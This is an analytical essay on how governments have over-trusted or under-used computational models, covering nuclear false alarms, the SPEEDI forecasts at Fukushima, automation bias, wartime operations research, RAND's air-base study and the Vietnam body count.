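# Over-trusted computational models in national security and public crises

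## What a decision model is, and what trusting it too much means

Governments use computational models and numerical measures to judge things their leaders cannot see directly, such as whether an army is winning, whether missiles are in flight, where a radioactive cloud will drift, or how many people an epidemic will put in hospital. Officials have begun to ask general-purpose AI models, or AI advisors, the same sort of question in ordinary language. Historians and official inquiries have examined many of the older cases to see whether leaders believed the numbers too readily. Some leaders did, while others had a good model and did not use it. In the nuclear false alarms, the people on duty mostly disbelieved incorrect warnings from a machine.

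A model's accuracy should be considered separately from how much weight people give its output. In June 1980, warning screens at American command posts showed hundreds, and at times thousands, of incoming missiles that did not exist. The error did little harm. No radar or satellite had detected anything, and the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the Defense Secretary to the President. In March 2011, during the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, a Japanese system called SPEEDI forecast that contamination would settle to the northwest that evening. Chino's *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* showed that later measurements supported the forecast. Although it was roughly right and helped to send a monitoring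 team to the right place, the forecast did little good overall. Officials did not use it to plan the evacuation, and people from the town of Namie fled into an area with more radiation (Iwasaki, 2013).

### From data to decision

A decision model is a formal procedure, usually run on a computer, that turns data and assumptions into an estimate, warning or recommendation for someone who must decide. Official definitions differ mainly in breadth. The British Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), a manual for government analysts, describes a model as a tool for studying part of the real world, and sorts models by whether they address what is, what might be, or what someone should do. Another British guide, *Quality assuring analysis*, includes anything with an input, a process and an output, even sums on the back of a napkin. American bank supervisors use a narrower definition.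 The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes simple arithmetic, as well as generative AI, on the grounds that the latter is new and changing fast. A broad definition is safer for wars and disasters, because governments have based decisions on figures as simple as a count of enemy dead.

Between the world and the decision lie several stages, and each has its own way of failing.

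The data can be false. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later recorded that test data got into the live American missile-warning system in November 1979. Assumptions can stand in for facts that nobody has. SPEEDI needed the source term (the amount, make-up and timing of the radioactive release), but no one could supply it, so the operators ran the system on a nominal value. The calculation can contain a coding mistake, or apply a sound formula to conditions outside its tested range. A fault can garble the output on its way to the screen, as in June 1980, when a small computer put stray 2s into messages that should have been strings of zeros. A correct output can still mislead if it is a single number without its range, or a map that shows where a plume will go but gives no usable dose.

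An official can remove the caveats from a model's output, withhold it, or send it to superiors before anyone has checked it. In 1979 the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone President Carter about a reported Soviet attack when he learned that the alarm was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. Bellona (2011) reported that one Japanese official dismissed SPEEDI's output as "a mere weather report", and that the people who ran the system replied that he had misunderstood its purpose. A leader can also use a model to answer a question its builders never designed it for. The Federal Reserve guidance for banks says that even a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs carries high risk if someone misapplies it. "The model failed" is therefore often a poor diagnosis, because it covers only one of the six stages.

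### Metrics, warnings, forecasts and scenario projections

People use the word "model" loosely for four different things, and each has a different test of being right.

A metric is a number chosen to stand for something harder to observe. It is a good metric if it changes with that thing, and an accurate count does not guarantee this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an American algorithm that picked patients for extra care using past health spending as its measure of illness. The spending figures could be accurate and the algorithm would still misjudge who was ill, because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on others who are equally ill. When researchers simulated the program with illness as the measure, the share of Black patients among those picked rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

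A sensor-based warning is a signal that something is happening now. A single alarm is right if the event is real. How much an alarm should worry anyone is a further matter, and it depends on the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs before anyone considers a particular warning. If $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the chance of an alarm when the event is real and $f$ the chance of an alarm when it is not, then

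$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Breast screening is the standard example, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) repeats the figures used here. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer, the test catches 80% of cancers, and it wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. So do 99 of the 990 healthy women. Only 8 of the 107 women who test positive, about 7%, have cancer.

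For a surprise nuclear attack, the base rate is far lower. Suppose the chance of attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system would catch every attack but gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine, so an officer has good reason to doubt an alarm that no other evidence supports. But the stakes also matter, and a minor, reversible precaution can make sense even at those odds. In June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines under a standing practice that applied even to data known to be ambiguous, so their doing so doesn't show that anyone believed the screens.

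A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen. If it is categorical, one event shows whether it was right. Most useful forecasts include a probability, and these can only be judged over many cases. It should rain on roughly seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain, so one dry day doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong.

A scenario projection is a statement of what would happen if stated assumptions held. It is right if the result follows from the assumptions, and events can test it only to the extent that the assumptions came true. A projection of deaths in an epidemic "if nobody changes their behavior" does not become false when people stay at home and fewer die. SPEEDI's hourly runs were projections of this sort, since they assumed the release of one arbitrary unit of radioactivity per hour. Their absolute quantities therefore meant little, but their directions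 and timings could be checked, and Chino found them mostly good to within a few hours, though poor in near-calm air. Much of the trouble with projections comes from readers who ignore the "if" and treat them as forecasts.

### Over-trust and under-use

Over-trust means giving a model's output more weight than its track record and the other evidence justify, and under-use means giving it less. Researchers have long studied both problems in cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman and Riley called them "misuse" and "disuse" in *Humans and Automation*.

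Much of the research on AI advice uses a simpler test. In the usual version, given in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. This is easy to score, but it is the wrong test for judging real decisions because applying it requires knowing how things turned out. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that it also leads to contradictions. In some experiments, people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they listen to it too little, yet when their losses are counted case by case, most come from accepting its mistakes.

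In an invented example, an official and a model disagree on a hundred yes-or-no questions. The model is right on eighty of them, but the official cannot tell from the files which eighty. The best policy is to follow the model every time and be wrong twenty times. By the outcome test, the official over-relied on the model those twenty times, but by any sensible standard the official never over-relied on it, because following it was the best policy available.

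Guo and colleagues replace hindsight with a comparison. They define a person's reliance level as

$$\gamma = \Pr[\,a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\,]$$

where $a$ is the final choice, $y^{AI}$ the machine's recommendation and $y^{H}$ the person's own judgement before seeing it. Over-reliance is a level above that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and under-reliance a level below it. The definition also brings out an error that has nothing to do with the amount of trust. Two officials may follow a model equally often while one of them picks the wrong occasions, and the loss from that ("discrimination loss") calls for a different remedy than telling people to trust the machine more or less.

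Nobody can compute $\gamma$ for a government that faced one reactor accident, because the method requires many comparable decisions with known answers. But we can still judge historical decisions by the same standard, which is what a reasonable person would have concluded from the evidence available at the time.

That standard is hard to keep to, because people judge decisions by their results. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave subjects descriptions of medical decisions and gambles along with their outcomes. The subjects knew they had all the relevant information that had been available to the decision-maker. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated one of the medical cases, in which a physician performs a bypass operation with a small stated risk of death. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision 1.66 on average when the patient lived and 0.88 when he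 died. When Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, ran the experiment with 692 people, the bias appeared even among those who said that outcomes should not count. Anyone reading about a lost war or a botched evacuation is subject to the same bias.

Outcomes are useful evidence, since a track record consists entirely of them. But according to *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), they can stand in for the quality of a decision only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision-maker has good incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. A weather forecaster comes close to meeting these assumptions, but a president in a nuclear crisis does not, so a single bad outcome cannot prove that a model was over-trusted or under-used.

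The model's advice must also have influenced the leader's decision. If a leader already meant to do what the model recommended, the match between advice and action is not evidence of trust. Guo and colleagues leave reliance undefined where person and machine agree, and von Felten and colleagues likewise discard such cases, because nobody can tell deference from independent agreement. Experimenters address this by asking participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Historians have to search minutes, diaries and draft orders for signs of what the leader intended beforehand, and of a change in the choice, its scale or its timing once the output arrived.

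### Goodhart's law, automation bias, validation and legitimation

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. If a call center pays its staff for short calls, some calls will be short because staff hang up on difficult customers. The health-spending algorithm had a different defect, because its measure was poor from the beginning and nobody was gaming the figures.

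Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, or despite having it. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, from the Swiss research funder SNSF, describes drivers in the town of Herisau who follow their navigation systems past warning signs onto a steep gravel road closed to vehicles. Experts do this too. Sánchez reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems working in hospitals, so the experiment demonstrates the effect but doesn't measure its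 size in practice.

People trained to use AI can still trust it too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They scored 84.9% with sound advice from ChatGPT and 73.3% when its advice contained planted errors in half the cases. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. The machine may also matter less than the name "automation bias" implies. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

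Validation means checking a model's outputs against what actually happened. For example, someone could validate a phone's rain forecast by writing it down every morning for a month and checking each afternoon whether it rained. Some organizations use the term differently. The Government Analysis Function uses it for checking that an analysis suits its purpose, while the Federal Reserve calls the comparison with events "outcomes analysis" and treats it as one part of validation. Without this comparison, a model's errors can go unnoticed. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. According to Sánchez, when researchers checked the alarm against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could not have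 noticed this because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. Nuclear warning systems are even harder to validate because, although their false alarms can be identified, they have never faced a real attack.

Legitimation is the use of a model to justify a decision favored on other grounds, or to shield it from criticism. For example, a couple who already want a particular house may build a spreadsheet to compare it with four others, then adjust the weights until that house scores highest. To an outsider, they seem to trust the spreadsheet a great deal, but they would buy the same house without it.

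### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each episode, from wartime bombing to AI advisors.

1. **What did the model measure?** The answer is often narrower than the label on the output. SPEEDI's hourly maps gave the path of a plume and could not give the dose that people under it would receive.
2. **Could anyone test it?** Some models had years of outcomes behind them, and some dealt with events that had never occurred. An untested model may still be the best thing available, but it has no track record to justify much weight.
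3. **What other evidence did leaders have?** In June 1980 the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the false missile counts, and they showed nothing. Disbelief was easy there. It is much harder where the model is the only source, or where the other sources draw on the same data.
4. **Did the output change what they did?** This is usually the hardest to answer, since leaders seldom write down what they would have done otherwise, and their memoirs come after the outcome. Where no record survives of what they favored beforehand, the charge of over-trust remains unproven, however bad the model was.

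## Wartime operations research and the RAND air-base study

During the Second World War, British and American commanders added scientists to their staffs to study ongoing operations. The scientists read reports of past attacks, worked out a change in practice that should improve results, and checked later reports for its effect. The British called this operational research and the Americans called it operations research. In 1941 the physicist Patrick Blackett formed a section at Coastal Command, the branch of the Royal Air Force that hunted German submarines. According to Lancaster University, he recruited physicists, mathematicians, communications experts, physiologists and biologists. By the end of the year he had moved to the Admiralty to do similar work for the Navy.

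Most of the wartime operations researchers' decision models were short calculations, but the researchers had a lot of data to put into them. Between August 1942 and January 1943, 94 convoys with about 3,600 ships crossed the North Atlantic, according to *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a US Navy analysis of the campaign. Because a convoy sailed every couple of days, the researchers would soon find out if a recommendation was bad.

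### Depth charges and ships' guns

Early in the war, Coastal Command's crews set their depth charges to explode at 100 or 150 feet. According to Lancaster University, planners had chosen the depth by estimating how long a submarine would have to dive between sighting the aircraft and the explosion, and how deep it could get in that time. Blackett's section accepted the calculation but objected that a submarine with time to go deep also had time to move away from where it dived, so the crew no longer knew where to aim. Crews could aim only at submarines on or just below the surface, and the charges exploded far beneath those. If the lethal radius was about 20 feet, as HistoryNet reports, a charge exploding at 100 feet could not destroy a submarine shallower than about 80 feet.

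*Coastal Command Tactical Instruction 41* told crews to use the shallowest depth-charge setting, 25 feet. American forces changed their setting from 75 feet to 25, which HistoryNet says made their charges five times as lethal and led the Germans to suspect, wrongly, a new explosive. That suspicion would have been partly right about the British, because the crews who received the 25-foot instruction were using depth charges filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive. Baxter, who credits Coastal Command with only one submarine kill before 1942, describes the Torpex depth charge as the weapon the command had been missing. A rise in British kills therefore doesn't measure the effect of the new setting alone. The argument for the setting is still sound, because it rests on where the submarines were when crews could hit them.

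Merchant ships carried guns to avoid being sunk, and a gun can help with that by spoiling a bomber's aim. The guns shot down few aircraft, so by that measure they looked like a waste of scarce weapons. The ships kept them after analysts compared ships that fired back with ships that did not and found that firing cut the chance of being sunk in a level bombing attack from 25% to 10%, according to Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic*.

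### Why large convoys were safer

Aircraft protected convoys well. By the US Navy's count for late 1942, submarines in contact with a convoy torpedoed an average of 0.60 ships a day if it had air cover and 1.75 if it had none. But nobody could be sure that enough extra aircraft would arrive to stop that autumn's losses. According to *May 1943* (2020), on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, the British analysts therefore looked for measures the Navy could adopt quickly and examined, among other things, the size of convoys.

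A large convoy might seem more dangerous because it gives a submarine more to hit. The records pointed the other way, and Weapons and Warfare summarizes the reasons. Submarines were about as likely to sight a small convoy as a large one. Their chance of getting past the escorts depended on the number of escorts per mile of perimeter. Once inside, a submarine sank the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size, since even a small convoy held more targets than it could attack. Let $q$ be the chance that submarines find the convoy, $m$ the number that then get past the escorts, $k$ the number of ships each of them sinks, and $n$ the number of ships in the convoy. Then

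$$\text{expected share of ships lost} = \frac{q\,m\,k}{n}$$

If the escorts are equally dense, the numerator does not depend on the size of the convoy, so doubling $n$ halves the risk to each ship.

A larger convoy needs fewer escorts per ship to keep the escorts equally dense, because area grows faster than perimeter. Suppose the ships sail in a square of side $L$ at a fixed spacing. Their number is proportional to the area, $L^2$, while the escorts guard a perimeter of $4L$. Four times as many ships therefore need a square with only twice the side and twice the perimeter. Four 20-ship convoys with six escorts each use 24 escorts in total, but a single convoy of 80 ships needs only 12 for the same protection. The real saving is slightly larger, because the escorts sail some distance $d$ outside the ships, along a line of about $4L + 2\pi d$, which less than doubles when $L$ doubles.

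This reasoning is grounds to expect the same pattern in convoys larger than those in the records, and American figures support it. The US Navy's analysts studied 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Submarines sank an average of 0.9 ships from convoys of 10 to 29 ships, 1.0 from those of 30 to 49, and 1.0 from those of 50 to 69. A ship in the largest group therefore ran about a third of the risk of a ship in the smallest, although each group averaged between six and seven escorts. The analysts warned that losses in studies of this kind were too few for unquestionable statistical significance.

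They also calculated that a ship in a 90-ship convoy would run only about a tenth of the risk of one in a 30-ship convoy. They got this figure by multiplying the separate effects of convoy size (0.56), extra escorts (0.55) and longer air cover (0.30), and had based the curve for air cover partly on qualitative argument. The reduction to a third came from counting sinkings, but the reduction to a tenth was a scenario projection. The projection also depended on the Germans keeping their tactics. If they had fired salvos of long-range torpedoes into the convoy from a distance, sinkings would have risen with its size. Royal Navy researchers studied that danger at the time.

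The Admiralty sailed larger convoys from 1943. Losses fell sharply that spring, but more aircraft and escorts had also reached the Atlantic, so the drop does not measure the effect of convoy size.

Convoys protected ships but also delayed them, because ships had to wait in port while a convoy assembled. In the Navy analysts' example, a ship spends 10 days at sea on each round trip. It spends another 15 days in port when convoys have 30 ships and 20 when they have 90, so the larger convoys make each round trip a fifth longer. Ships in American coastal convoys carried only 69% of the cargo they could have carried sailing alone. The analysts assumed monthly losses at sea of 4% in convoy and 20% alone, and found that convoys would deliver more cargo in total only after six or seven months. The decision to use convoys therefore depended partly on how long the war would last, which analysts could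 not determine from the records of sinkings.

### RAND's first bomber study

The US Army Air Forces wanted to keep this kind of help after the war. In 1946 they set up Project RAND inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, and in 1948 it became an independent nonprofit corporation (Hounshell, 1997, *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*). Its staff hoped to build a complete science of warfare, and they called their method systems analysis. Operations research had mostly improved the use of equipment already in service, but RAND's staff used systems analysis to choose whole forces for future wars, so they had no records of those wars to work from.

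In the first large attempt, a team under the mathematician Edwin Paxson looked for the best way to bomb the Soviet Union. The team calculated results for more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs, and finished soon after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. It recommended a large fleet of cheap bombers much like those of the Second World War. Air Force officers, most of them pilots who wanted a faster and more advanced aircraft, hated the recommendation.

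The trouble was that Paxson's team had chosen to optimize damage per dollar in a single strike. In a single-strike calculation, a bomber that returns and can fly again is worth no more than one that is lost. And by counting only dollars, the team ignored how little material the United States had for making atomic bombs.

Leaving the supply of bombs out of the model could reverse its result, and more computing would not reveal the error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cheap bomber costs 1 unit and has a 50% chance of reaching its target, while an advanced one costs 3 units and has an 80% chance. A budget of 300 units buys 300 cheap bombers, which deliver 150 bombs, or 100 advanced ones, which deliver 80. But if the country owns only 100 bombs, the cheap fleet delivers about 50 and the advanced fleet still delivers 80.

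The pilots' hostility proves little, since they would probably have disliked any study that recommended old-fashioned aircraft. But the study's faults were real, so the Air Force was not under-using it by rejecting it. RAND's next broad analysis, on air defense, also failed to produce a workable general approach. Its managers then turned to narrower problems, including where to base the bombers.

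### The air-base study

By the usual account, the Air Staff asked RAND how to acquire and build overseas bases at the least cost. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician whose later calculations on missile defense also caused a dispute, led the work. The full report, by Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, was *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), known by its number, R-266.

The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, was due to have about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers by 1956, including reconnaissance versions. A B-47 could fly 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refueling, but the Soviet industrial heartland was at least 3,300 nautical miles from the nearest American base. The command therefore planned to move almost all of the medium bombers overseas when war broke out. They would wait on foreign bases for several days before their first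 strike and continue operating from there.

Wohlstetter and his colleagues pointed out that a base close to Soviet targets is also close to Soviet bombers. They asked how much of the force would survive a Soviet atomic attack, and what it would cost to destroy a given set of targets with the surviving bombers. This changed which spending looked worthwhile. In one comparison, better defenses for the overseas bases added 30% to the cost of each bomber bought but took 35% off the cost of each bomber that survived to fight.

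The RAND study estimated that if the Soviet Union aimed 120 bombs at the Strategic Air Command's bases in the United States, a single mass raid could destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers. If crews had enough warning to fly the aircraft away, the loss fell below 20%. Most overseas bases could not expect that much warning. Five-sixths of the overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea. One medium-sized atomic bomb would typically wreck at least 80% of the aircraft exposed on a base.

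The team compared four ways of basing the B-47s in wartime. For each, they estimated the cost of a campaign against Soviet industry under two possible Soviet attacks on the American force, a light one with 30 bombs and 200 bombers and a heavy one with 120 bombs and 400 bombers.

| Wartime basing | Main weakness | Cost of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas bases near the Soviet Union | Bombers destroyed on the ground | Moderate under a light attack, as high as air refueling under a heavy one |
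| Overseas bases farther back | Bombers still exposed, and more refueling needed | High under a light attack and higher under a heavy one; worst overall |
| US bases, with refueling in the air | Most of the money goes on tankers | High |
| US bases, with refueling stops on the ground overseas | A few hours' exposure at each stop | Lowest, and little affected by the size of the attack |

A summer campaign with air refueling cost 320% as much as one with ground refueling, even before counting Soviet attacks on the bases. Tankers caused the difference. A tanker-supported B-47 force cost three times as much at 3,600 nautical miles as at its unrefueled range, and ten times as much at 5,200. A refueling base added only about 15% to the three-year cost of a bomber wing. The study recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and landing them overseas only to refuel, with stops of two or three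 hours at the bases nearest Soviet territory.

The Air Force reasonably objected that bombers stationed near their targets can strike more often. *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1952) addressed this objection, starting from an estimate that a force based overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as one based at home. R-266 assumed that overseas bombers flew twice as often and found that, for the same budget, a home-based force with ground refueling still destroyed targets faster, because the overseas force had to spend so much on supplies, defenses and bombers that never took off.

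Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended that unidentified aircraft on the radar network automatically trigger an evacuation, at a threshold low enough to send the bombers up two or three times a year. They accepted that almost all of these alarms would be false, because an evacuation was a precaution that crews could reverse and would give them practice.

### How much the study changed

RAND began the work in the summer of 1951, sped it up in 1952 at the request of General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, and finished this phase in 1953. According to RAND, the team briefed the work throughout the Air Staff and at several commands. From early 1954 the Air Force revised its plans. Instead of operating all its medium bombers from overseas, it planned to keep some wings in the United States and send them through foreign bases on the way to their targets, much as the study had recommended.

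RAND's influence on this is disputed. Hounshell judges that the study perhaps affected Air Force policy more than any other RAND systems study up to 1962. R-266 itself contains evidence that its influence was smaller. The Air Force already planned to operate its heavy bombers from home, using overseas bases as stops, and to evacuate its American bases. Wohlstetter and colleagues attributed the revision of the old system to the growing Soviet stockpile, which Air Force planners could recognize without RAND. The Soviet Union also tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, the year the first phase ended.

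The Air Force's earlier plans are on record, which is rare in such cases. It had intended to send nearly every medium bomber wing overseas, and it changed course soon after the briefings. Most likely, the briefings hastened a change that Soviet weapons would eventually have forced, and made it cheaper than an all-tanker fleet would have been. They did not turn the Air Force against foreign bases, and Wohlstetter didn't want them to. In 1960, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, he called such bases indispensable.

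Hounshell also complains that well-known books by Bruce Smith, Fred Kaplan and Gregg Herken tell RAND's history largely through this one study, which he compares to describing an elephant from its tail. This focus also makes systems analysis look more dependable than it was, since Paxson's study and the air-defense study were RAND work too.

### When the numbers deserved trust

The wartime analysts had frequent feedback and an outcome they could count. If larger convoys had been a mistake, the count of sunken ships would have revealed it within months. Nobody could validate R-266 in this way because the war it described never came. Its loss figures remain scenario projections.

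The best substitute was sensitivity testing, in which an analyst changes an uncertain input and checks whether the recommendation still holds. Wohlstetter and colleagues varied the size of the Soviet attack, which they admitted they could not reliably estimate, and the same basing system came out ahead each time. When they instead fixed the budget and counted the targets destroyed, that system's lead grew. Such tests cover only the inputs that someone thinks to vary, as Paxson's 400,000 combinations show. R-266 stated that it had considered only the bombers already planned and, for the most part, one set of targets. It also acknowledged that overseas bases had advantages against targets such as supply lines, where the bombing schedule had to change quickly. In the same year, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) warned that the defenses recommended for the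 1950s would be entirely ineffective against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with almost no notice.

The successful analysts were also free to question the goal they had been given. Blackett thought that operations research groups had mostly found the vital problems themselves rather than received them from the operational staffs. Convoy size was one of those problems, according to the Naval Submarine League's review of a history by Budiansky. Some commanders resented this independence. Air Marshal John Slessor, who opposed a proposal by Blackett and his colleague Williams to move bombers onto submarine patrols, wrote that the scientists "must stick to their lasts." Had they kept to the questions they were given, they might have just refined the 100-foot depth setting and counted the aircraft that ships' guns shot down. RAND's contract gave it similar freedom, and Wohlstetter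 used it to turn a question about construction costs into one about survival. Paxson had the same freedom but chose a poor goal, so independence helps only if analysts also learn from the people who know what is scarce.

RAND's methods spread to Robert McNamara's Pentagon in the early 1960s. During the Vietnam War, his staff had new figures every month but no agreed way to measure success.

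## Measuring the war in Vietnam

Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, had built his career on statistics, first in the Army Air Forces during the Second World War and then at the Ford Motor Company. At the Pentagon he created a Systems Analysis office, and he wanted numbers on Vietnam as reliable as the ones he had used at Ford. Such numbers were hard to get because South Vietnam had no front line, so commanders couldn't follow their progress on a map as they had in the Second World War, and the communist guerrillas, whom the Americans called the Viet Cong, lived among the villagers.

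American officials began by measuring what they could easily count, mostly their own side's effort. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history, gives an example from 1964, when American advisors began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons. In an instance of Goodhart's law, the patrols moved to crowded waters, where they could search many boats quickly, and away from places where they were more likely to find guerrillas.

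McNamara did not accept every number he saw. In October 1963, State Department analysts used the sort of statistics he treated as authoritative to show that the war was going badly. He was furious, and asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk to make sure it never happened again. By December he admitted that the war was going badly.

### The crossover point

In February 1966 McNamara and Rusk met General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, in Honolulu and gave him goals for the year. According to *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), these included bringing more of the population into secure areas, denying the Viet Cong more of their bases, and removing enemy soldiers at least as fast as the enemy could replace them. Westmoreland thought this last goal, called attrition, had to come first. The moment when enemy losses overtook replacements became known as the crossover point.

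Nobody needed a computer for this, but it was a model all the same. If $N_t$ is the enemy's strength in month $t$, $R_t$ the replacements (local recruits plus soldiers arriving from North Vietnam) and $L_t$ the losses, then

$$N_{t+1} = N_t + R_t - L_t$$

and strength falls whenever $L_t$ exceeds $R_t$. The arithmetic is beyond dispute. The strategy also needed an assumption about what determines $L_t$, namely that losses depend mainly on how hard the Americans fight. If so, enough battalions on enough operations must eventually reach the crossover point.

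An enemy that can usually decide whether to fight can control some of its losses. In an invented example, such an enemy can replace 8,000 men a month and loses 3,000 in fights and bombardments it cannot avoid. It can lose another 5,000 in attacks of its own choosing without shrinking. If the Americans step up operations and raise the unavoidable losses to 5,000, the enemy can cut back its attacks until it loses only 3,000 men in them, which keeps its total losses at 8,000. The Americans benefit from facing fewer attacks, but they won't reach the crossover point until the unavoidable losses alone exceed 8,000.

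McNamara's own Systems Analysis office made this argument in May 1967, in an internal article on the strategy of attrition. Thayer (1975), who ran the office's work on Southeast Asia, included the article in the collection *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*. The analysts took detailed accounts of 56 firefights from 1966 and sorted them by how each had begun. In 37 of them, the enemy had ambushed or assaulted the Americans. In 7 more, American troops had run into a well-hidden enemy who knew they were coming. The enemy therefore had the advantage of surprise in 79% of the fights.

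The analysts then read the Army's reports on 77 operations to find the circumstances in which enemy soldiers were killed or captured. This second test was weaker, because the reports were too vague to classify about two-thirds of these losses. Of the rest, 62% occurred in fights the enemy had sought. A separate Army study of different battles found that the enemy had started 88% of them.

In September 1968 the office used another method to test whether the Americans controlled the pace of the war. If they did, deaths on both sides should rise and fall with American and allied operations. The analysts found little or no such relationship, but enemy attacks accounted for about 85% of the variation in both sides' combat deaths. This correlation doesn't prove who was in control, and the figures for enemy dead were doubtful. But the relationship was even stronger for American deaths, which the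 military counted accurately.

The fighting of 1968 fits the argument that the communists could control their own losses. When they chose to attack across the country from late January, an average of 403 Americans died in combat each week for 21 weeks, according to *The War in Numbers*. The communists' own losses were heavy enough to weaken their forces seriously, so they did not always use this control well. In July they held back, and their deaths fell sharply despite a very high level of allied operations. The analysts estimated that the communists could sustain the early 1968 rate of losses for at least three more years.

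The argument reached readers in the White House, the CIA and the command in Saigon. Thayer's office sent out about 350 copies of its report each month, and 52 of the 55 readers who answered a questionnaire called it useful. But the first page stated that the report was not an official publication and did not necessarily reflect the Secretary's views. Some readers complained that it left distorted impressions, and the Army sent in rebuttals. The studies undercutting attrition also appeared after the government had committed itself to the policy, according to *Too Little McNamara?*, Time's review of a book about the Systems Analysis office by Alain Enthoven, who had run it, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith. The United States had 385,300 troops in Vietnam at the end of 1966 and 485,600 a year later.

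McNamara may not have needed persuading. In a secret memorandum of October 14, 1966, reprinted in Macmillan's *Reading the American Past*, he told President Johnson that enemy morale had not broken and that the enemy meant to keep the Americans busy and wait them out. So the Pentagon's own staff had produced good evidence against its implicit model, and the Pentagon gave that evidence too little weight.

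### The body count

The American command needed to estimate enemy losses to know whether it was near the crossover point, and its main source was the body count. After a fight, the unit involved counted the enemy dead and reported the number up the chain of command. Headquarters then added 28 men for every 100 counted, rising to 35 by 1967, to allow for wounded soldiers who would die later or never fight again.

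Officers reported the body counts by which their superiors judged them. H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded the American-led forces in the 1991 Gulf War, led a battalion in Vietnam. He recalled that when he told callers on the radio that he did not know his body count, they answered, "Well, make one up." According to his obituary, Douglas Kinnard, a general who served in Vietnam and later became a political scientist, overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not getting harder to find (*Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013)).

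Kinnard later sent 60 questions to the 173 Army generals who had held command in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, according to War Room, the Army War College's online journal. World of Books puts the response rate at 67%. Of those who replied, 61%, or about 70 generals, said that the body count was "often inflated", according to *Vietnam War body count controversy*. Kinnard later told the Washington Post that 61% had called it "grossly exaggerated", a stronger claim. The generals were answering after a lost war, and some may have wanted to distance themselves from its methods, but the generals were also admitting to something that had happened under their own command. Junior officers said much the same in a 1970 Army study, in which some described being given quotas and told to recount until they met them.

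The pressure also affected what units did. Army officers generally commanded in the field for six or twelve months (Askonas 2017, *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*), which was too short to build up a district's government but long enough for an aggressive commander to raise his body count. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but only 748 captured weapons, about 15 dead per weapon. Guerrillas often carried off weapons, but a gap that wide suggests that many of the reported dead were unarmed civilians or never existed. Officials working to win over the villages were furious that the operation had undone years of their work. The division's commander later received a promotion and a higher command.

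*The War in Numbers* disputes that the United States greatly overstated enemy losses. Fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died could have died where American or South Vietnamese troops were able to count them. Artillery and bombs killed men in places that nobody inspected afterward, disease killed others, and survivors carried bodies away. These uncounted deaths may have equaled or outnumbered the invented ones. The American total was 851,000 communist soldiers killed by hostile action from 1965 to 1972. The Vietnamese government has since reported 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing.

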